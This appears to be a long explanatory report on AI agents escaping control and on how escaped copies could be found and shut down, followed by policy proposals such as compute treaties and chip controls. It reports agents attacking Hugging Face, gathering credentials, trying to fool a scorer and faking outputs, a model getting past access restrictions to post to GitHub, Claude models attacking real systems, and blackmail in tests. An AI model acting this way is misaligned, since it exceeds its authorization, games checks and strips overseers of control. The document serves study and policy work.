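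Most of the agents had an impossible task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An agent with such a task would look for a way around it, find the board, and discover other agents with the same problem.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's version had no such scorer, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked.

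OpenAI (2026) had said on July 21 that the agents were after test solutions. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting credentials or access to shared systems more generally, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely.

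The agents' interest in credentials is a small but real example of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever access might be useful to the group. They divided up the work, and one agent with an unusually large computing budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After some cases of mistaken identity, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

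But the agents showed little attachment to their own runs. Several joined experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, or to end their run, because the results might help the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it would "accept permadeath", and it did. Others hesitated, but the reasons Wijk and colleagues quote are that they might waste a large remaining budget or lose the chance to pass. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more budget left. Bostrom expects much the same of a program with many copies.

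The agents also generally understood that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90 percent joined it, many after noting in their reasoning that nobody had authorized it. A few refused. OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The investigators scanned roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

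Neither company has reported that any model's weights moved. The models ran on OpenAI's servers, and the commands they wrote ran on Hugging Face's. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack soon faded. The investigators think some outside process killed them, which would not have stopped a copy running on its own hardware.

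The investigation has two weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also covered only events up to July 13. It left out the agents' later move against OpenAI's own systems, which matters more for the question of escape, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

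### The model that posted to GitHub

On July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI described a separate and much milder case. A model trained for long-running tasks had found an improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had told it to report its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead submitted its code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, as the contest's public instructions tell participants to do. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had failed to get past them and had given up on that part of the task.

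OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to the model, added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access.

The case resembles the shutdown tests because the model had two conflicting sets of instructions. Here, though, OpenAI's order was clear and backed by a technical barrier. The model treated the barrier as part of the problem to solve, as Omohundro predicted in 2008. Its goal in getting out was to post the code, and it achieved that goal.

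### Four Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox, whereas the Claude models in four incidents at Anthropic already had internet access because of a configuration error. Each incident involved a different model in a capture-the-flag exercise, a mock attack on a practice target. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. Anthropic ran the tests with a partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

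Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Mythos 5 did the most to get around obstacles. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It eventually published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 systems installed it, and used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 did all this to obtain a flag, whereas Sable looks for money to rent hardware it can run on.

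The other models reasoned differently about where they were. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but it continued in most reruns from that point. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

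Anthropic first explained these incidents mostly as accidents, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated, but it has since revised that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but generally attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw single pieces of the evidence without the history. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue.

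It found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight.

Two other organizations have reported similar events. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute described unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, though Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. Meta has said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

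### Leaving without wanting freedom

Together, the incidents support one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. No one had given these models a goal of escaping, and nothing suggests that they had developed one. An impossible task, a lot of persistence and a reward for passing were enough to make hundreds of agents leave a sandbox and attack a company. This is a reason to doubt that an AI will stay put as long as it doesn't hate its confinement.

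The incidents don't support the next step in Sable's story. None of the agents is known to have tried to take its weights, find its own hardware or keep running after its task was over. Someone could have stopped any of them by ending a job on a known computer, so none escaped in the sense that matters here, even though OpenAI failed to supervise its agents properly for weeks. Their behavior fits the bottom row of the table above and METR's earlier finding that agents overstep limits to finish tasks but not to gain long-term power.

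This may be partly because the tasks were short. An agent with a few days to find a flag gains little by ensuring its long-term survival. An equally persistent agent on a year-long project, such as running a business, would have much more reason to guard against shutdown. Nobody has published a comparable record of agents on tasks that long.

OpenAI also reports that on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the software library and used it to regain administrator control. The group's position could therefore improve from week to week even if no single agent survived. An AI that did want independence could build on what earlier agents had left behind.

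However, these were hacking tests with the safeguards turned down, which is close to the worst case. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If that applied equally to each of the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Seven agents might never have found one another, though a single message board might have been enough for them to do so.

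The cause may also be fixable. OpenAI found in its review that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The company is now rewarding models for recognizing a broken task and stopping. This could work well to keep a model from leaving to finish a task. It would be less effective on a model with a lasting goal of its own, which might learn to stop during training but not afterward.

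### Hidden abilities and recognized tests

Sable is such a model, and it conceals what it can do, including its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the same hypothesis found with Claude on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

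A real AI reached the result that Sable hides, and a mathematician at its developer published it. This is some evidence that Claude does not hide its best mathematics. Someone who had put the chance that it does at 50 percent, and thought a model hiding its abilities would still reveal such a proof one time in five, should now lower that chance to about 17 percent.

But the proof is very weak evidence about other abilities. A model could be open about number theory and still hide how well it can break into computers, and a spectacular theorem might even make people trust the model more. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sable, by contrast, worked unobserved and could choose which answers to hand in.

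There is already evidence that AI agents conceal their actions on a small scale. At least 20 percent of the OpenAI agents in the investigators' transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, all small, obvious tests of the technique. The intended target was almost always the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. But a record altered to fool a scorer would also mislead a person who read it.

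Models can also recognize when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said it was being tested.

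Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two later models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also kept saying that it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was not.

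Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 before releasing it, and says those tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

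## Whether escaped copies could be found and shut down

Anthropic's tests missed how much harm Mythos 5 was willing to do, so a developer might not learn that a model would escape until it had already done so. People would then have to find its copies on machines the developer doesn't control.

If an AI runs in only one data center, the owner knows where the machines are and can switch them off without asking anyone. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) objects that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to more. But how many owners are involved matters more than how many data centers. A developer can withdraw its own model everywhere because it has contracts with the companies that run it. If copies are running on machines that belong to 50 companies in 20 countries, someone has to find each copy and then persuade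 or legally compel the machine's owner to shut it down. If they miss even one copy, the AI may be able to spread again.

### What every copy still needs

An escaped AI no longer depends on its developer, but it does depend on other people's equipment.

| What a copy needs | Who can cut it off | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data center owners, utilities, courts | Backup power on the site |
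| Chips | Hosting firms and other owners | The owner may not know what is running |
| A network | Hosting firms, network operators | Other connections, and a copy can run offline |
| Money, if it rents its chips | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | False names and spare accounts |
| Stolen access, if it doesn't rent | The owner of the machine | The AI may have another way in |
| Someone else's model, if the agent is only text files | The company that runs the model | Other companies may offer the same weights |

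Hosting firms are in the best position to shut down an escaped copy, because they can cut off one customer without harming the rest. They also know who rents the 134 linked chips that a full copy of Sable needs. At the prices Palisade Research gave, those chips would cost up to $45,000 a week, so freezing the AI's accounts could stop that copy within a billing period, unless the AI had money elsewhere.

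Cutting off electricity is a less dependable way to shut down an escaped AI than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough. They argue that a shutdown would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, and cutting power from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to locate the AI before they could seek a court order.

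### How fast removal has to be

Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of b a day, and people remove copies at a rate of r a day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − r)t)

The population shrinks only when r is greater than b. Anthropic's researchers thought small models might take days to double in number. If the doubling time without any removals is three days, then

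b = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 a day

At 0.23 new copies per day, a copy takes about 4.3 days on average to make another. The population doubles sooner than that because the new copies also make copies. To shrink the population, people have to remove copies in less than 4.3 days on average.

| How long the average copy survives | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Halves every 2.6 days |
| 4 days | Halves every 37 days |
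| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days |

At two days, a million copies would fall to about one in 51 days. At four days, the same decline would take two years.

The population of copies could grow even if people removed most of them almost at once, because a few could survive on the machines of the least careful owners. If nine copies in ten last one day and the tenth lasts 60, the average is 6.9 days and the population grows. A similar spread seems likely. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out about two days after they broke in, but two of the organizations that Claude entered had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

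The model also leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Limited hosts.** Suitable machines run out, so growth slows. This matters most for large models, which can use few machines.
- **Adaptation.** The copies people find first are the easy ones, and the survivors may learn from their loss. Either would lower r over time. Defenders also learn, which would raise it.
- **Reinfection.** A cleaned machine with the same weakness can be taken over again.
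- **Limited staff.** The formula assumes that removals keep pace with the number of copies. If defenders can clean only 10,000 machines a day, they fall behind once there are more than about 43,000 copies. With no removals, one copy would reach that number in 46 days.
- **Dormant copies.** Weights on a disk need no GPU, so they are much easier to keep than a running copy, and harder to notice.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a response plan that separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which makes sure it can't return. If people restore the networks after containment alone, they face the same threat again, and the AI may have learned from its failure. Neutralization can never be complete for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run it again.

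### A botnet that came back

The closest precedents are police operations against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from criminals. Emotet was one of the largest, infecting more than 1.6 million computers in under ten months by the US Justice Department's count. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled it and used them to send the infected computers an update, which deleted Emotet on April 25. In mid-November, another criminal network began installing a new version of Emotet on computers that network had already infected.

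The operation shows that governments can clean a huge number of machines without visiting each owner. But Emotet was back less than ten months after the seizures, which shows that a takedown may achieve little if somebody still has the program and a way to distribute it.

Escaped copies of an AI could be harder to stop than the Emotet botnet. Computers infected with Emotet relied on servers for commands, so seizing a few hundred servers cut off the whole network. An AI copy with its own weights can choose its next step without commands, and it may refuse an update from the police. Emotet also needed people to rebuild it because it couldn't redesign itself, and police can look for those people.

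In other ways an AI would be easier to deal with than Emotet, which was small enough to run on almost any office computer. Even a modest language model needs far more memory and processing power. Agents that consist only of text files are closer to Emotet, because they stop working if every company that serves a suitable model refuses them. The same is partly true of the Toronto researchers' worm, in which a few GPU machines ran the model for the rest.

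### RAND's last resorts

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity, a government might consider far more destructive measures. Vermeer examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead far above the ground. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak, the field reaches 50,000 volts per meter, so even a one-centimeter antenna picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small electronics. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The strongest part of each pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth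 of the world's land would take about 150.

The pulse might damage power grids more reliably than it damaged the AI's chips, which would deprive people of the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the global internet would keep copies from spreading and coordinating, and there are three ways to attempt it:

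- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **The address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the root servers at the top of it, nine of them American. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for perhaps a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
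- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would interrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies. It would also leave all existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to hunt for them without internet access. The slow, patchy connections left after a shutdown would make it very hard to move Sable's eight terabytes, but an agent made of 50 kilobytes of text could still get through.

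Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies and delete them. It could have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find chips wherever it could. But an AI with enough autonomy to win might be too autonomous for people to control, and the vermin would also take computing power from everyone else. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for neutralization because they can't quickly cut off power, chips or networks.

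Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore the top priority. The study supports this for an extreme case, in which the AI can survive without human maintainers and has already spread around the world or soon will. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centers, which would be the obvious response to Sable in its first months. It provides little evidence about whether people could stop a few copies in known places.

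### An exercise in which nobody knew whom to blame

RAND also tested how officials might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

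In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could ruin the response it needed.

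Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines.

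Many players said that an AI spread as widely as the one in the second half might be nearly impossible to stop. That is weak evidence about a real escape, because RAND wrote the spread into the scenario and gave players no chance to prevent it. Also, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. The finding about blame is more useful, because a real case has since raised the same problem. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out a week before it learned whose they were. A company can remove an intruder without knowing where it came from, but a government needs to know before it decides whether to retaliate.

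### The plans that exist

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no agreement on the warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

When OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems raises one of its most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. Thirty minutes is much shorter than 4.3 days, but at 10 gigabits a second it is long enough to copy out two terabytes. The rule also applies only while the agents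 are on machines OpenAI controls. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are drawing up contingency plans for a runaway AI.

Governments have done more to require reports of AI incidents than to prepare to respond to them. California, New York and the European Union all require companies to report incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system becomes dangerously capable. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) connects President Trump's remark that people will "always have something to stop them" to efforts to build shutdown tools. Colgan and colleagues' findings suggest that, at least for electricity, the legal power to use such a tool quickly doesn't yet exist.

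In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and began a 120-day review (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The review reportedly covers how Washington should respond to AI incidents. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, want it to go further and prepare for the worst case. In November, California and members of Congress put forward proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, none of which is law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that they leave unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who may order a shutdown but not how anyone would carry it out.

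China's written plans go further. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the country's existing emergency system, which already assigns responsibilities, is a good foundation for handling AI. The British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Listing a risk is a start, but it doesn't enable anyone to find an escaped copy or switch it off.

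All of these plans would be harder to carry out if copies were running in several countries. Gruetzemacher notes that no country could manage a widespread incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Under the plan, governments would also match their response to the harm, shutting down vital infrastructure only when the AI threatened to do at least as much damage as the shutdown. Stockpiles of food and medicine would reduce the damage from a shutdown, making leaders more willing to order one in time.

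### A few large copies or many small ones

Sable's 2,000 GPUs hold about 14 full copies, so investigators would have at most 14 places to find. If they had a 95 percent chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they would have about a 49 percent chance of stopping all 14. A small model might have 10,000 copies. Even if investigators had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, about ten would survive, and if those doubled every three days, there would be 10,000 again in a month.

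Ten surviving copies of a small model might be little more than a nuisance, but a single copy of Sable could plan its next move better than the people looking for it. Defenders could use stronger AI models against the small copies, though they might not have a model stronger than Sable. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after a highly capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backups elsewhere. During that period, anyone who knew which firms were hosting it might be able to stop it with a few phone calls.

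An AI could also use a few full copies to direct many small helpers. Investigators should go after the full copies first, since the AI could replace the helpers as fast as people removed them. Messages from captured helpers might lead back to the machines that direct them, as they often do with botnets.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to plans like these by arguing that the time to act is before such a system exists. Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize the book as concluding that humanity has no tools that could reliably save it afterward. Gruetzemacher thinks this kind of assumption is why so few people have studied how to respond. The book's argument is convincing for Sable's third year, when it controls most of the world's computing power, but less so for its first week, when it has only its 2,000 GPUs. Even in that first week, people could stop Sable only if they had already agreed on who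 would search, who could order a shutdown and which companies would carry it out.

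## Limits on building and running such systems

Finding one company's data center is far easier than finding copies of an AI on other people's machines. Several proposals are therefore meant to take effect before an escape is possible, by limiting which systems anyone may build and how developers run them. They range from a worldwide halt that could last decades to one company's decision to delay the start of its next model's training by six weeks.

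### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop work toward superintelligence everywhere. Their book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, offers sample wording in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Miotti (2023) had already proposed a similar limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban any AI system that took more than an agreed amount of computation to develop.

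The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has since produced a much fuller plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The agreement measures training in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). The limit on post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent) comes from MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

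| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and a technical body monitors it |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site | Illegal |

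The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. In training, each can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach the absolute limit, someone with 16 would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. They would pass the lower threshold, where monitoring starts, in two weeks. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rules, but it couldn't quickly train anything close to the upper limit.

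The agreement would stop Sable from being trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For Sable's four trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 240 times the limit. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, but even if Sable used a twentieth, its training would take 12 times the limit. Many existing models also took more than the limit to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. The agreement would let people keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

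Inspectors would start with the chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence services and whistleblowers, then move large clusters to a few sites where inspectors could check what they were computing. Either country could demand a short-notice inspection of the other.

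If a state or company tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, or in an emergency, they could attack the facility with malware or weapons. They would have to justify the attack publicly, limit the damage to others and end it once the work stopped.

The agreement also restricts research, though its drafters say they regret this. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks. Research is much harder to inspect than a data center, but Scher and colleagues think inspecting it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them. The difficulty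 of enforcement also limits how low the thresholds can go. One argument in an online discussion of MIRI's reasoning is that if 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, were enough for superintelligence, enforcement would be so impractical that no plan should depend on it.

The most obvious objection to these limits is that governments won't agree to them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. In September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and suggests starting with small steps, such as secure channels between American and Chinese officials. The two countries have taken one such step, a new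 hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Critics also worry that a worldwide system for monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than such a system would. This reply holds only if someone could control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could, so anyone who agrees with them would have to argue instead that surveillance is better than extinction.

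The draft may also be out of date already. It limits training but leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that once someone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research, a halt would also have to control how people use it, which takes more invasive measures. By METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research a year later. A halt that began now might therefore have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

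### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats rather than a treaty to keep states from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk if it loses control of the system, and can dominate other states if it keeps control. Every powerful state therefore has a reason to sabotage a rival project that gets too close, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing the data center. They expect this threat to stop states from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading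 AI powers.

Like the treaty, this would stop an AI during its development, but each state would rely on its own spies rather than on checks by a shared body. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

A rival might have little time to act. Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run that Galvanic regards as a test, so a foreign government would have to hear about the run, realize what it meant and act the same night. More openness about data centers would help only if it revealed what the chips were computing, and the plan would then begin to resemble MIRI's inspections. Threats also work only on people who know they are doing what the threat forbids, and Galvanic isn't trying to dominate anyone and doesn't know it is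 losing control.

Deterrence is more plausible if progress is gradual and developing superintelligence takes many months in enormous data centers, because spies would have time to notice. Whether deterrence would work depends partly on whether Collier or the book is right about sudden jumps in progress.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a model. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, people who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face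 a "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping design weapons of mass destruction. Sen. Bernie Sanders’ office says the ban would cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

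Sable has several of these traits by the end of its first night. The ban covers possession and internal use as well as release, so Galvanic could not comply by keeping the model to itself. The new department would monitor leading systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw today's AI because of what later systems might do, noting that the bill's own sponsors say current models can hack into computers and automate research. The objection is right about the facts. Even the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. In reply to a similar concern, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The six traits are sensible things to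 watch for, but they are too broad for criminal law, since a model that can bluff in a card game would count as able to deceive humans.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if it passed, the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The bill would therefore also require the government to seek international agreements.

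### Finding chips and switching them off

Governments could also control chips without banning any training. There are three main ways to do it.

**Registration** would give every advanced chip an entry in a database. The manufacturer would record the first buyer, and each owner would report a sale, a move or the chip's destruction. Spot checks would verify the chips' recorded locations. Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's supply.

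**Location checks** use the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometers

away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometers. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

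**Remote disabling** could work through expiring licenses. A chip would need a new signed license every month, for example, and would slow down or stop without one.

Registration and location checks would help inspectors find a secret cluster but would do little against Sable. Its copies may be running in ordinary data centers, on correctly registered GPUs whose owners don't know what is running on them. Remote disabling could stop those copies, but only after investigators work out which chips to disable.

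Nvidia argued in 2025 that building a kill switch into chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. The objection is serious if the hacker might be a superintelligence, which could disable its opponents' chips and leave its own running. Expiring licenses would reduce the risk because chips would not need to accept outside shutdown commands, but the system's security would then depend on keeping the signing key safe.

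The United States controls exports of advanced chips by law, but it has not enacted the newer measures. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among three bills that Amodei was still asking Congress to pass at the end of November. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software that would let data-center owners monitor their chips, including their location. Remote disabling remains a proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location features to chips a fairly well-defined technical problem, and enforcing export controls a much messier one. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about the technology, noting that an owner could decline to install an update, so inspectors would still need to reach the chips in person.

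### Self-replication as a red line

Some limits apply to what an AI can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

Companies had begun to write similar limits into their own safety policies, but later weakened them. Air and colleagues trace the changes.

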